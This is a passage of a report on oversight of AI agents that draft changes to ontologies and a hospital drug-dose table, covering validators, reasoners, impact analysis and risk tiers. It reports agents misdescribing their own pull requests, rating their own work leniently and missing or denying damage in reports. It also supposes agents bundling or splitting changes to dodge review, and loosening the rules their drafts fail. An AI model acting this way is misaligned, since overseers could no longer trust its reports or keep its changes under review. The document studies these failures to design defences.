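People settle most of the content in the first two steps, before Copilot starts work on the file. This narrows the agent's task, and Tan and colleagues describe its current jobs as well defined. In a hospital that worked this way, a pharmacist would agree the wording "3,000 mg for patients with liver disease" before the agent drafted the row. That would probably have prevented the mistake, but it would also have used up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

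Use of these tools grew quickly. In June 2025, Tan and colleagues were still exploring DRAGON-AI, a tool for generating ontology content. By early 2026, when they revised their paper, the editors had merged 73 pull requests created by Copilot.

That shows the workflow is practical, but Tan and colleagues don't report how many pull requests the editors rejected or how much they corrected, so we can't tell how accurate the agent was. The published steps also don't prevent an editor from writing a ticket and then approving the agent's version of it.

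### Results from similar ontologies

*AI semantics for biomedical data integration* (McLaughlin, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the May 2026 release of the Experimental Factor Ontology, which covers diseases and traits among other things, included 97 terms that agents had drafted and curators had reviewed. Another 27 were under review in June. One pull request can contain many terms, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the Cell Ontology's 73.

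McLaughlin and colleagues also gave their agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three expert curators the same ticket. The ticket was for 104 terms from other ontologies and five new disease terms. The agents took 42 to 61 minutes and the curators 78 to 175, though the curators' time included quality checks that the agents' work would still need. The agents wrote the most complete definitions and differed from the curators about as much as the curators differed from each other.

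One request was for "bronze diabetes", an outdated name for hemochromatosis, which the ontology already contained. Only one of the three curators added the name to the existing term as a synonym. The other two and the agents all created duplicate terms. A proposal to add a record should therefore list the closest existing records, so that the approver can see whether the new one is needed.

Mondo had worse results. Its agent had opened 26 pull requests by 20 December 2025. Editors had merged 11 and closed 14 without merging, and one was still open. Another tally in *Dragon-AI-Agent PR Analysis* lists 15 as merged, 11 of them after changes.

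Seven of the 14 failures concerned a single term, argyrophilic grain disease, because the agent kept opening new pull requests when a reviewer asked it to update the existing one. Without those seven, the share merged rises from 44% to 61%. The two edits that removed content by mistake were in requests closed without being merged, so they never reached the ontology. *Mondo*, a paper about the ontology, counts more than 5,000 pull requests since 2017, so the trial was small by comparison.

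Merge rates reflect the choice of tasks as much as the agent's ability. Over ten months at Microsoft, 67.9% of pull requests from Copilot's coding agent succeeded, compared with 87.1% of those from staff, but people had chosen which tasks to give the agent. Merge rates also don't show how much correction a draft needed. According to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), developers often have to revise agents' code substantially before they accept it.

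### How much to put in one proposal

A proposal should contain one decision. If a sensible approver might accept one part and reject another, the parts should be separate proposals. Edits that would be wrong on their own should go in the same proposal. For example, if the hospital changed a limit from 4,000 mg to 4 g, the number and the unit would have to change together, because changing only the unit would raise the limit to 4,000 g.

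Evidence from software favours small proposals. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues studied about 33,000 pull requests by coding agents and found that the unmerged ones tended to be larger and touch more files. This doesn't prove that size caused the failures, because harder tasks may need larger changes.

A harmful edit is also easier to miss in a large bundle. Suppose an agent submits 60 corrections to manufacturers' telephone numbers and one new dose limit under the title "Update manufacturer details". If the approver reads six of the 61 edits at random, the chance of seeing the dose limit is about 10%. The agent might do this without intending to deceive, because it found the new limit and the new telephone numbers on the same labels and put everything in one file.

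If an agent bundles changes to 60 telephone numbers with a change to a dose limit, a program can split the bundle by risk tier before anyone reviews it. The telephone numbers can then go through as a standard change, while the dose limit gets its own review. The program should also write the title from the fields that would change, so that an agent can't give a dose change a harmless-sounding title.

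Sorting by risk tier won't help if all 61 edits are dose limits. The approver should then decide on each one separately, with no button to approve them all.

The number of edits in a proposed change is only a rough guide to its risk. The Cell Ontology's editors once stopped classifying endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, as a type of epithelial cell. As a result, software reclassified more than 40 cell types.

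Splitting a change into small steps can hide as much as bundling changes together. If an agent raised a 4,000 mg limit by 5% ten times, the limit would reach about 6,500 mg, though no approver would have seen a rise of more than 5%. Each dose proposal should therefore show the row's limits over the past year as well as its current value.

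## Checking the proposal with deterministic validators

A validator is deterministic because three inputs fully determine its verdict:

verdict = *V*(proposal, data snapshot, rule version)

The snapshot covers the drug table and the saved sources, but anything else that could change the verdict must also be an input. A rule that a label must already be in force depends on today's date, so the date belongs in the snapshot. If a rule looks up a drug code on a website, the validator should save the reply, because the website may give a different answer tomorrow. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for groups of agents, defines determinism in much the same way and includes the rule version, result and justification in every decision record. With such a record and the saved inputs, an auditor can rerun a check from last year and get the same verdict.

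A language model instructed to act as a validator doesn't meet this definition. *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment* (2026) has a "Feasibility Validator" that screens rules written by another agent. The paper calls the validator's judgements deterministic, but the validator is a model working from a prompt. It could serve as the optional checking agent, whose comments go to the approver.

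Programs can also catch more bad proposals than models do. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used code and a model to check the same decisions by a small language model. The code caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a user's requirements, and the model caught 59.0%. The code relied on a list of requirements that a model had extracted from the request, and errors in that list explained the harmful decisions it missed. A deterministic validator can still be wrong, since even a program that passed every proposal would be deterministic.

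### Seven checks, from cheap to costly

Most of the work in running a check is getting the records it needs. The hospital could run these seven checks in order and stop at the first failure.

| Check | Example rule | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Type and unit | The dose is a positive number, and the unit is mg or g | The proposal |
| Permitted range | This drug's limit lies between 500 and 6,000 mg a day | The pharmacy's list of ranges |
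| References to other records | The row exists and is still at the version the proposal names | The drug table |
| Constraints across fields | A replacement keeps the old row's patient group | The old and new rows |
| Logical consistency | The patient group can have members | Formal definitions of the groups |
| Quotation | The new dose appears in the cited sentence | The saved label |
| Policy | Nobody who requested the draft or controls the drafting agent may approve it | Records of requests and of who controls each agent |

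Range checks are good at stopping gross errors. Hospital infusion pumps have similar limits, and *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that staff had programmed some infusions at up to 29 times the maximum. A range rule would stop a limit of 30,000 mg, but it can't determine whether 3,000 or 4,000 mg is correct.

When a reference check fails, the error message can help or mislead the agent. The design in *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) rejects any identifier missing from the current ontology and returns the valid ones. This is useful for a mistyped drug code. But if the hospital's list of patient groups had no entry for liver disease, an agent that tried "liver disease" and got back "all, adults, children" might well choose "all", and its next draft would pass the check.

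Constraints across fields catch combinations of values that are wrong even though each value is valid by itself. The example rule stops an agent from changing the general limit to one that applies only to liver disease, which would leave everyone else with no limit. The validators in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) check clinical-trial reports by recomputing each percentage from its count *n* and total *N*, as 100*n*/*N*, and comparing it with the printed figure.

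The database should enforce as many of these rules as it can, so that they still apply if something bypasses the validator. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write database updates that had to follow six rules, but left the rules out of the prompt. None of the 60 results contained any check. When the prompt included all six rules, 40 of 60 results silently skipped an update that broke a rule, 15 raised an error, four still had no check, and one was empty. Many of the checks could also fail when two updates ran at once.

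Most databases can enforce rules about a single row, a unique key or a reference to another record, but few can enforce a rule that spans several tables. A validator can also miss a conflict between two pending proposals. If each adds a liver-disease limit for the same drug, both can pass because neither limit is in the table yet. The relevant checks therefore have to run again when each change is written to the database.

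LinkML's *How It Works* describes a program that checks quotations by looking for an exact match in a saved copy of the source, after removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. The program rejects blank quotations because an empty string would match every document. According to its documentation, it confirms only that the text exists and does no fact-checking.

Doses need stricter matching than ordinary prose. The text "500 mg" occurs inside "1,500 mg", so the hospital's validator has to compare whole numbers. It should also reject ellipses, which LinkML's program accepts, matching the parts on either side separately. "Other adults ... 3,000 mg" would pass that check because both parts occur in the label, even though the label gives 4,000 mg for other adults.

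The policy check runs before anyone has approved the proposal, so the validator can only list the people who are not allowed to approve it. The commit service uses this list later.

### What a reasoner finds

A reasoner is a program that works out what follows from a set of formal statements and reports contradictions. Suppose the hospital's definitions make everyone under 12 a child and state that no child is an adult. A limit for "adults under 12" would then apply to an unsatisfiable class, meaning one that can have no members.

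Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*, put a reasoner into a workflow for drafting ontology definitions:

1. A language model receives a term's name and its parent terms, and writes a definition.
2. A model extracts formal statements from the definition, such as "part of: skull".
3. A program matches every relation and object to an entry in the ontology. If one has no match, the model gets the error and rewrites the definition.
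4. A program puts the new statements into a copy of the ontology in place of the term's old ones, and a reasoner looks for unsatisfiable classes.
5. If the new term is unsatisfiable, the model revises the formal statements but leaves the definition's wording alone.

Each repair loop allows up to five retries. The entity error rate is the share of drafts that fail step 3. The logical inconsistency rate (LIR) covers only the drafts that pass it:

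LIR = drafts that the reasoner finds unsatisfiable / drafts that reach the reasoner

Matching names to entries worked well. The hardest test used 973 terms from Uberon, an ontology of anatomy, chosen for their strong constraints, such as a statement that two classes share no members. Repair cut the entity error rate from 52.3% to 2.5% for one model and from 31.0% to 2.3% for another. Repairing contradictions was less reliable on the same terms.

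| Model | Drafts that reached the reasoner | Unsatisfiable before logic repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 949 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 950 | 28 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 951 | 12 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 914 | 11 | 10 |

An LIR below 3% is weak evidence that the definitions were right. For the same terms, before any repair, at most 21% of the extracted statements matched those that human curators wrote. Some of the others may be true, and the models are small and old. Still, the reasoner accepted nearly everything that reached it, because a false statement can be consistent with the rest of an ontology.

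A reasoner also depends on the constraints people have written. It found no contradictions in the Disease Ontology, where only 26 of 11,454 terms had strong constraints in the 2023 release. Because step 5 changes only the formal statements, a term can pass the check while its wording still contains the original mistake.

### Why a validator must fetch its own inputs

Suppose the drafting agent sent the validator the text of the drug label along with the proposal. If the agent had garbled that text into "the maximum is 3,000 mg for all patients", the quotation check would find those words in the text and pass the quotation. Rerunning the check would not expose the error, because the result would be the same each time.

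Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, calls such a verdict "deterministic and false". To prevent it, the book's AAM/5C model divides its policy engine's inputs into attested and self-declared attributes. An attested attribute comes from or is signed by a component other than the agent under evaluation. A self-declared attribute, such as stated intent or confidence, comes from the agent itself. Only attested attributes may support an authorisation, and self-declared ones may only make the outcome stricter.

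Goujon's example is an agent that proposes a discount for a customer. A signed policy sets the maximum discount, and the context must carry another component's signature and be less than 60 seconds old. The agent also reports a score for how well the discount fits its goals. A low score lowers the maximum, but a high score can't raise it. A missing score counts as low, so the agent can't avoid the lower maximum by omitting the score.

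The hospital's validator should likewise read the current row from the drug table and the label from the archive, and recompute the label's digest. If the agent reports low confidence, the proposal can go to a second pharmacist, but high confidence should not exempt it from any check or review.

Fetching records also matters when nobody has falsified anything. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of workplace agents, pairs situations in which the requests are identical but a record elsewhere in the system makes the action permissible in only one. A validator that checked only the request would return the same result for both.

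The scheme relies on intact components to attest to the data, and it also fails if someone compromises the policy engine. The book is a conceptual design with no measurements, so it supports the logic of separating the inputs but can't show how often separation would prevent a bad change. At the hospital, the evidence agent still chooses which passages go into the packet. The validator can confirm that a passage is genuine, but it can't detect that a more important one is missing.

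### The mistaken draft passes

Proposal P-0318, which sets a maximum of 3,000 mg for all patients, passes all seven checks. The dose is a positive number of milligrams within the permitted range. The row exists and is still at version 7. The patient group is still "all", which can have members. The cited sentence in the saved label contains "3,000 mg". A program requested the draft, so the policy rule excludes only the pharmacist who controls the drafting agent.

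All of those verdicts are correct. They show that the row is well formed and that the number comes from the label, but no rule compares the patients in the sentence with the patients in the row.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, describes this limit in general terms. A program can check a claim against a record if the record contains the relevant conditions. For example, if a search returns a page of 100 accounts and reports a total of 343, a program can reject the claim that there are 100 accounts, because the total is on record. But nothing inside the data system can establish that a formal operation matches an informal need, and Zhang leaves that judgment to a person or a clarifying question. The label's condition about liver disease is also informal, because it exists only as prose.

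Even careful writers can easily claim more than their evidence supports. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that its author checked the paper's own criteria by requiring every numerical claim to match a verbatim quotation from its source. Five of the first 15 claims failed, and four of those were broader than the evidence.

The hospital could add a rule that refuses a limit for "all" when the cited sentence contains "in patients with". That rule would catch P-0318 and is worth having, but the next label might use "hepatic impairment" instead or put the condition in a table heading. A longer list of phrases would catch more errors but also refuse more good drafts. Chen and colleagues tested a strict gate that relied partly on word lists. It blocked every harmful decision that resulted from planted text in their tests, but it also refused between 11.1%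 and 45.8% of ordinary requests, depending on the model. The test favoured the gate, because they had derived the word lists from the attacks' own templates.

A structured label with the patient group in its own field would be a better remedy, because the validator could then compare the groups directly. Until manufacturers or regulators supply such labels, a person has to read the sentence.

### Who may write, change and waive the rules

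The pharmacy should decide what the rules require, and a programmer should code them. In the AAM/5C model, nobody may both write and audit policies for the same area. Goujon requires both of the model's human signatories to approve in advance any change that permits more, such as a higher ceiling. Either signatory alone can impose certain restrictions immediately, on the grounds that a refusal creates no new security risk.

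That reasoning applies only partly to a drug table, where rejecting a draft can delay a correction that patients need. One pharmacist could reasonably tighten a rule overnight, but a second should review the rule and the drafts it rejected the next day.

An agent can usefully draft rules, for instance after noticing that pharmacists keep rejecting drafts for the same missing condition. But it shouldn't be able to enact them, because it could then loosen the rules that its own drafts fail. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions and separates drafting rules from enacting them. A language model proposes rules offline but can't change the rule base or take part in live decisions. A proposed rule must address a failure seen in training, stay consistent with the existing rules, preserve protected conclusions and pass tests on held-back cases.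 The accepted rules are fixed before the system goes into use.

Those tests can show that a rule works on past cases, but people still have to decide whether the hospital wants it. It makes sense for a program to run the draft rule first on old proposals, both good and bad, and then on live ones without blocking them. Kalumin and Deshpande suggest such a provisional stage for database constraints. If the results look right, two people sign the rule and it gets a new version number. The validator then has to recheck any proposals still waiting for approval.

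A waiver lets one proposal proceed despite one failed rule. It should record the rule, the proposal's digest, the reason, an expiry date and the person responsible, who must not have requested the change. Nobody should be able to waive the rule that separates proposer from approver. If the same rule needs frequent waivers, the pharmacy should change it.

The system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) is more permissive. When it prompts a user about an action, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which creates a standing rule that takes priority over the others. For governed data, this would let one person permanently change the rules with a single click.

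Requiring a second person doesn't necessarily make waivers rare. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to get a password from a pharmacist before overriding a warning, and the passwords changed daily. Doctors still overrode 65.3% of the warnings, but the procedure prevented them from doing so by absent-mindedly clicking a button. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a simpler precaution, in which anyone who orders a dose outside the normal range must type the dose twice. The hospital could require the same when someone waives a range rule.

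### When to refuse, and the cost of refusing too often

The validator should block the change whenever a check can't finish, an input is missing or no rule covers the operation. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a system that gives no answer if evidence is missing or its checker is unavailable, and that allows only one repair after a failed check. A limit on retries is sensible for the drug table too, because an agent with unlimited attempts may find a draft that satisfies the rules without being any more accurate. The approver should also see the failed attempts.

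Some checks will never finish. Feng and colleagues first tried the HermiT reasoner, which failed to finish even with 400 GB of memory, so they used ELK, which supports less of the ontology language's logic. Switching to a weaker check is reasonable if the organisation adopts it openly as a new rule version. Skipping the check whenever it ran out of memory would let through the proposals that were hardest to test.

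A refusal should also show whether the draft broke a rule or an input was missing. Xiong and colleagues' system blocks an action in both cases, but labels it "forbidden" if it is outside the agent's authority and "waiting" if it lacks a condition it could still meet. If the archive is offline, "waiting" means to the pharmacy that the draft may be fine. Since patients with liver disease stay on the 4,000 mg limit in the meantime, a long wait should trigger an alert to the on-call pharmacist, who can use the emergency procedure.

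False refusals can outnumber correct ones even when a validator is fairly accurate. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposals are bad, and the validator refuses all 10 but also 5% of the good ones. It then refuses about 50 good proposals, so only one refusal in six is correct. Staff who see this will start asking for waivers by habit or look for another way to edit the table.

Hospitals have seen this with dose warnings. In the neonatal pump study, staff overrode 8,075 of 10,168 warnings about a soft maximum, which the pump allows them to exceed. The pump blocks any attempt to exceed a hard maximum, but five of the 20 blocked attempts that the researchers reviewed may have been staff trying to prime the pump quickly. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, cites a study that found 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides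 of dose warnings, compared with 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

Repairing the rule is usually the best response. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found high override rates for dose-range warnings even after a hospital had tailored them, and recommends revising the ranges again. Other rules apply in the wrong setting. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a warning meant for hospital admissions that appeared when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record.

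The pharmacy should therefore review samples of both refusals and passes. Goujon sets a target of refusing fewer than 0.5% of legitimate actions, and treats a refusal rate of zero as a warning that the check may only appear to work.

If P-0318 reached the live table, it would cause false refusals of its own, and doctors who got used to working around the wrong limit might also work around correct ones.

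## Working out what the change would affect

Proposal P-0318 has passed validation, which means it is well formed and the rules permit it. Impact analysis, which NIST's control CM-4 requires before a change, predicts what would happen if the hospital applied the proposal.

A valid change can still do a lot of damage. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to act safely, includes an invented task in which an agent loads a garden shop's spring catalogue. The standard loader deletes each matching product before inserting the new version. This is usually harmless, but in 8% of runs it would also delete 57,946 customer reviews belonging to 15,627 products. Nothing is wrong with the new product rows, so the agent can discover the problem only by counting the rows that depend on the old ones before replacing them.

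A program can do that counting for every proposal. The hospital's impact program works in five steps:

1. It follows recorded dependencies from the changed row to everything that uses it.
2. It applies the change to a copy of the data.
3. It reruns the dependent queries and rules on both the original and the copy.
4. It compares the results.
5. It counts the differences and lists the records, systems and people involved.

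These steps can all be deterministic. An agent can help by looking for unrecorded dependencies and explaining the differences in plain English.

### Following the dependencies

Databases record some dependencies as foreign keys, which are fields that point to a row in another table. Other dependencies come from lineage, the record of what each piece of data was copied or calculated from. The program lists everything that uses the changed row, then everything that uses those things, and continues until it finds nothing new. Starting from the dose row, it first finds the prescribing software and a weekly report on high doses, then a ward dashboard that displays the report.

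Language models are unreliable at working out what a change would affect. *DW-Bench* (Ahmed and Sakar, 2026) tested three models on 1,046 questions about how the tables in five databases connect. With tools for following links, the models answered 87% to 90% of the questions correctly, but they averaged about 12% on those that combined lineage with foreign keys. When they received the output of an ordinary graph algorithm, they scored at least 99.5% overall. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use one for a calculation that a short program does exactly.

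The recorded dependencies must include fields that a query uses but does not copy into its output. *LINEAGEX* (2025), which describes a tool for extracting lineage from SQL, reports that GPT-4o found the columns that received a changed value but missed those a query used only to match rows. A dose report, for example, might use the patient group to select rows without displaying it.

Some dependencies aren't on record at all. Seedat (2026), in *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, gives the example of a monitoring system in which someone renames a measurement. Any alert that refers to the old name stops working, and no error message appears. Seedat proposes scoring every item in a system by combining two signals:

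impact = *λs* + (1 − *λ*)*p*

Here *s* measures how closely the item's text resembles that of the changed item, *p* is a score that passes along recorded dependencies and shrinks with each step, and *λ* sets the balance between them. In a toy system with 13 items and five test changes, searching by dependencies alone found 79% of the affected items on average, searching by text alone found 87%, and an equal mix found them all. But only 45% of the items flagged by the mix were affected, compared with 93% for dependencies alone.

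An agent can do a similar search by reading the hospital's scripts, reports and manuals for mentions of the drug. Because many of its suggestions will be wrong, they belong in a separate list of possible effects until a person confirms them. Confirmed dependencies are recorded so that the program finds them next time.

### Trying the change on a copy

A data branch can serve as the copy. *Git4Data* (2026) describes an exact way to compare the branch with the original. Each row counts as +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so identical rows cancel out and only the differences remain.

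For P-0318, this comparison finds one changed row, as expected. Rerunning the blocking rule on the drug's 1,150 current prescriptions is more informative. None exceeds 4,000 mg a day, but 96 exceed 3,000 mg, so the new limit would block those 96 (8.3%) when they came up for renewal.

Hospitals already test new warnings before showing them to clinicians. *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* describes an alert about risky opioid and sedative prescriptions that its developers first ran silently. One trigger, meant to catch early refills, matched about 17% of prescriptions. Many were for patients who had got a refill at a scheduled appointment, so the developers changed the threshold.

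The program should count newly blocked and newly allowed prescriptions separately for each drug, because increases and decreases can offset each other in a total. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department whose new drug reference database covered fewer medicines than the old one and gave no warnings about duplicate prescriptions. After a switch like that, the total number of warnings could fall even if some drugs triggered more.

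A trial that only reads data can miss serious problems. Seedat recounts how RevenueCat, which handles app subscriptions, rehearsed a database upgrade in 2022 by checking data consistency and read speed, without replaying any writes. After the switch, most of its backend systems failed under the live load. The hospital should therefore run a day of old prescriptions through the copy, with outgoing connections switched off so the test can't send messages to real wards.

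Writes can also set off other writes. Many databases have triggers, small programs that run automatically when certain data change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid, causing a trigger to add a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the change inside a transaction, a group of writes that the database can still cancel, and records all the writes before deciding whether to keep them.

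In tests on three database tasks, Zhang and colleagues used triggers to add, remove or alter data without the agent's knowledge. EffectMatch stopped all 27 of these runs, while a rule that examined only the submitted SQL stopped none. However, EffectMatch locks the tables while it checks them, and an approver may need hours. A copy of the tables is therefore more practical for the impact report, and a transaction held open is better suited to the final write.

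### Testing for intended and unintended effects

The count of 96 doesn't settle whether blocking those prescriptions is the purpose of the change or a mistake. Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2027), in *AgentOnto*, describe a way to test this. AgentOnto is a system that answers questions about a company's data, using an ontology to define its business terms. When someone confirms that a definition is wrong, AgentOnto drafts a revised ontology and runs two groups of checks, each consisting of a question and its expected answer:

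- Correction checks cover answers that should change.
- Retention checks cover answers that should stay the same.

AgentOnto adopts the revision only if it passes both groups of checks, and otherwise keeps the old ontology. The dose limit could have one check of each kind.

| Check | Test prescription | Expected result | Result under P-0318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 3,500 mg for an adult with liver disease | Blocked | Blocked |
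| Retention | 4,000 mg for an adult with a healthy liver | Allowed | Blocked |

The retention check reveals the missing condition, which none of the seven validation checks detected. Its expected result comes from the dosage table in the evidence packet. Someone other than the drafting agent has to write these checks, because an agent that treated the new limit as applying to everyone would set the expected result to "blocked" for both prescriptions.

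Pan and colleagues tested 22 corrections to an ontology for US air-quality data. They used 29 questions to test the corrections and 29 to test whether answers that had been right before stayed right. AgentOnto, which revises the ontology, answered every question correctly. Two other methods left the ontology unchanged and gave the model the feedback as text. Each answered 89.7% of the correction questions correctly, and they preserved 89.3% and 86.2% of the answers that had been right before. At a manufacturer that used AgentOnto, the system passed 20 of 24 test tasks before a confirmed update and all 24 afterwards.

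The evidence is promising but limited. Pan and colleagues prepared 44 corrections across two datasets but reported results only for the air-quality half. Retention checks also cover only the cases someone thought to include.

Such tests can be noisy. In one of their comparisons, they left the ontology unchanged, but the language model reproduced only 22 of 29 previously correct answers. If a system that depends on the dose table uses a language model, the hospital should first rerun that system several times without the change to see how much its answers vary.

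Hospital staff can run similar checks by hand. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes researchers who loaded new dose limits onto test infusion pumps for a neonatal unit. They first entered the usual doses to confirm that no alert appeared, then entered deliberate errors that should trigger one.

AgentOnto rejects any revision that fails a check, which is too strict for the drug table. If the manufacturer really had lowered the maximum for everyone, the retention check itself would be out of date. The impact report should list the failed check first and leave the decision to the approver.

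### Why the proposing agent should not write the impact report

The agent that drafted P-0318 interpreted the label as lowering the limit for all patients, so it could report the 96 prescriptions accurately and still describe them as overdoses the change would prevent.

Agents also sometimes misdescribe their own changes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests and found that the description badly mismatched the code in 1.7% of them. This is a rough estimate, since their automatic measure detected just over half of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. They also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0% it understated the scope of the change.

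A model may also rate its own work too leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated an action as safer and more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when they saw it in a fresh context.

Asking the agent to report afterwards on what happened isn't a good substitute for working out the effects beforehand. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open-weight models database tasks that contained hazards. At least a fifth of the trials that did damage ended without a usable report, usually because the agent ran out of turns. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, the agents missed or denied the change.

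A program should therefore produce the counts from the database. If the hospital also wants a plain-English explanation, a separate agent can write it in a fresh context, without seeing the drafter's stated reason. The report should show the program's counts beside this explanation.

### A fixed rule for the risk tier

Once the counts are ready, a program can assign the risk tier. IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, lists the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy among the factors that determine risk. At the hospital, the agent can never write to the table, so its autonomy is the same for every proposal and the rule needs only the first two factors and the number of patients affected. The pharmacy would choose its own thresholds, but a rule might look like this.

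| Tier | When it applies |
|---|---|
| High | The change blocks more than 20 current prescriptions or more than 2% of a drug's prescriptions, raises or removes a limit, fails a retention check, or has effects that the hospital can't count or hasn't shown it can undo |
| Medium | Any other change to a dose, unit or patient group, or any other change that alters a dependent result |
| Low | Everything else, such as a new telephone number for a manufacturer |

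P-0318 goes into the high tier because it blocks 96 prescriptions, which is 8.3% of the total, and fails a retention check. The percentage matters for rarely used drugs, where blocking ten prescriptions might affect a third of the patients. The count would be misleading for a raised limit, which blocks no current prescriptions but could allow an overdose later, so raising a limit needs its own condition.

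The rule shouldn't depend on the hospital being able to undo a write. Kaya and colleagues compared databases with their default settings and no extra backups. On MySQL and SQLite, about 15% of trials permanently destroyed protected rows. On Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before emptying or deleting a table, none of the 432 trials did. The MySQL result is partly due to the test setup, which discarded a log that might have helped restore the data.

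An undo option can also expire. By default, ClickHouse lets users restore a deleted table for only 480 seconds, so a deletion that someone notices after ten minutes may be permanent. Restoring a dose limit doesn't give patients the doses they already missed, which is why the rule depends on the number of people affected as well as whether there is an undo step.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* similarly divides agents' actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk actions go ahead automatically, medium-risk actions go ahead with an operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. A gateway applies the tiers before the agent can act. The hospital's rule is stricter because even a low-tier change needs approval, though a person may approve a whole class of changes in advance.

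AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* covers changes to the agents themselves and sets the required checks by type of change. Minor rewording of a prompt needs only automated tests, while giving an agent more autonomy also needs approval from a technical lead and a business owner. The guidance recommends testing rollback every quarter, which would also suit the drug table. It allows automatic approval of low-risk changes when an approver doesn't respond, but changes to governed data should require explicit approval.

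Neither document gives numerical thresholds for sorting changes or limits their combined effect.

### Splitting a change to stay in a lower tier

Without a limit on combined effects, an agent could get around the sample rule by splitting P-0318 into five proposals, each adding a 3,000 mg limit for one age group. If the 96 prescriptions were spread evenly, each proposal would block 19 or 20 of them, or about 1.7% of the total. Each proposal would fall into the medium tier unless a retention check covered its age group.

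The program can prevent this with a second comparison. It takes the table as it stood 30 days ago, applies every later or pending change to the same drug, and counts each affected prescription once. Counted this way, the five proposals together affect 96 prescriptions, so all five go into the high tier.

The limit should apply to each drug, since several agents could stay under a per-agent limit by splitting the changes between them. A limit on the whole table would catch more splitting, but it would also push unrelated corrections into the high tier whenever the pharmacy was busy. An agent that spread its changes over several months could still get around a 30-day limit, so the program should also make a yearly comparison.

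### What impact analysis can miss

#### Missing lineage

Impact analysis can easily miss dependencies created by a shared category. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who weren't already taking a drug to help them quit. The alert used a list of such drugs that included every form of varenicline. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes went on sale, the software automatically added it to the list, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers discovered the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the product.

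Wright and colleagues collected nine faults of this kind. They recommend automatic notices when an existing drug becomes available in a new form, and searches for lists that mix forms that act on the whole body with forms that act locally, such as eye drops. The hospital could run the same searches whenever an agent proposes a new drug.

#### Stale copies

The trial copy can be out of date by the time someone reads the report. If the program counted 96 prescriptions on Monday, there might be 110 by Thursday. The report should give the time the copy was made, and the program should repeat the count shortly before the change goes through.

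Other systems may also keep old values after the main table has changed. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes 11 hospitals that send dose limits to their infusion pumps. Typically, 75% of the pumps have the new limits within 72 hours. Others are in storage, on ambulances or at other sites. With 3,500 pumps of the main type, about 875 could still be using the old limits after three days. The impact report should list such copies and how long each usually takes to update.

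Summaries are harder to trace than copies. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, notes that systems often correct a fact without re-examining the summaries and decisions based on the old value. An agent that summarised the hospital's dosing rules last month could keep giving the old limit.

#### Effects outside the organisation

Suppose a neighbouring clinic downloads the hospital's drug table every night. The impact program can list the clinic but can't count its patients, and the hospital's undo step can't reverse what the clinic has already done with the data. EffectMatch has the same limitation with outside services that don't let it test a change first. It can check the available evidence afterwards and stop any later steps, but it can't undo the effect.

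The hospital could ask the clinic to run the same count on its own prescriptions and send back only the total, which would keep patient records private. If the clinic didn't reply, the hospital couldn't count the effect on the clinic's prescriptions, so the sample rule would put the change in the high tier.

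## The human decision

A pharmacist receives proposal P-0318 with its evidence packet, seven passed checks and an impact report that places it in the high-risk tier. The pharmacist can approve it, edit it, reject it or ask for more evidence. If the pharmacist does nothing, the dose table stays as it is.

A program applies the same checks to every proposal, but a pharmacist who reviews many of them gets tired. The hospital therefore has to decide which questions are worth a person's attention and how to keep everything else from taking up their time.

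### Decisions that stay with a named person

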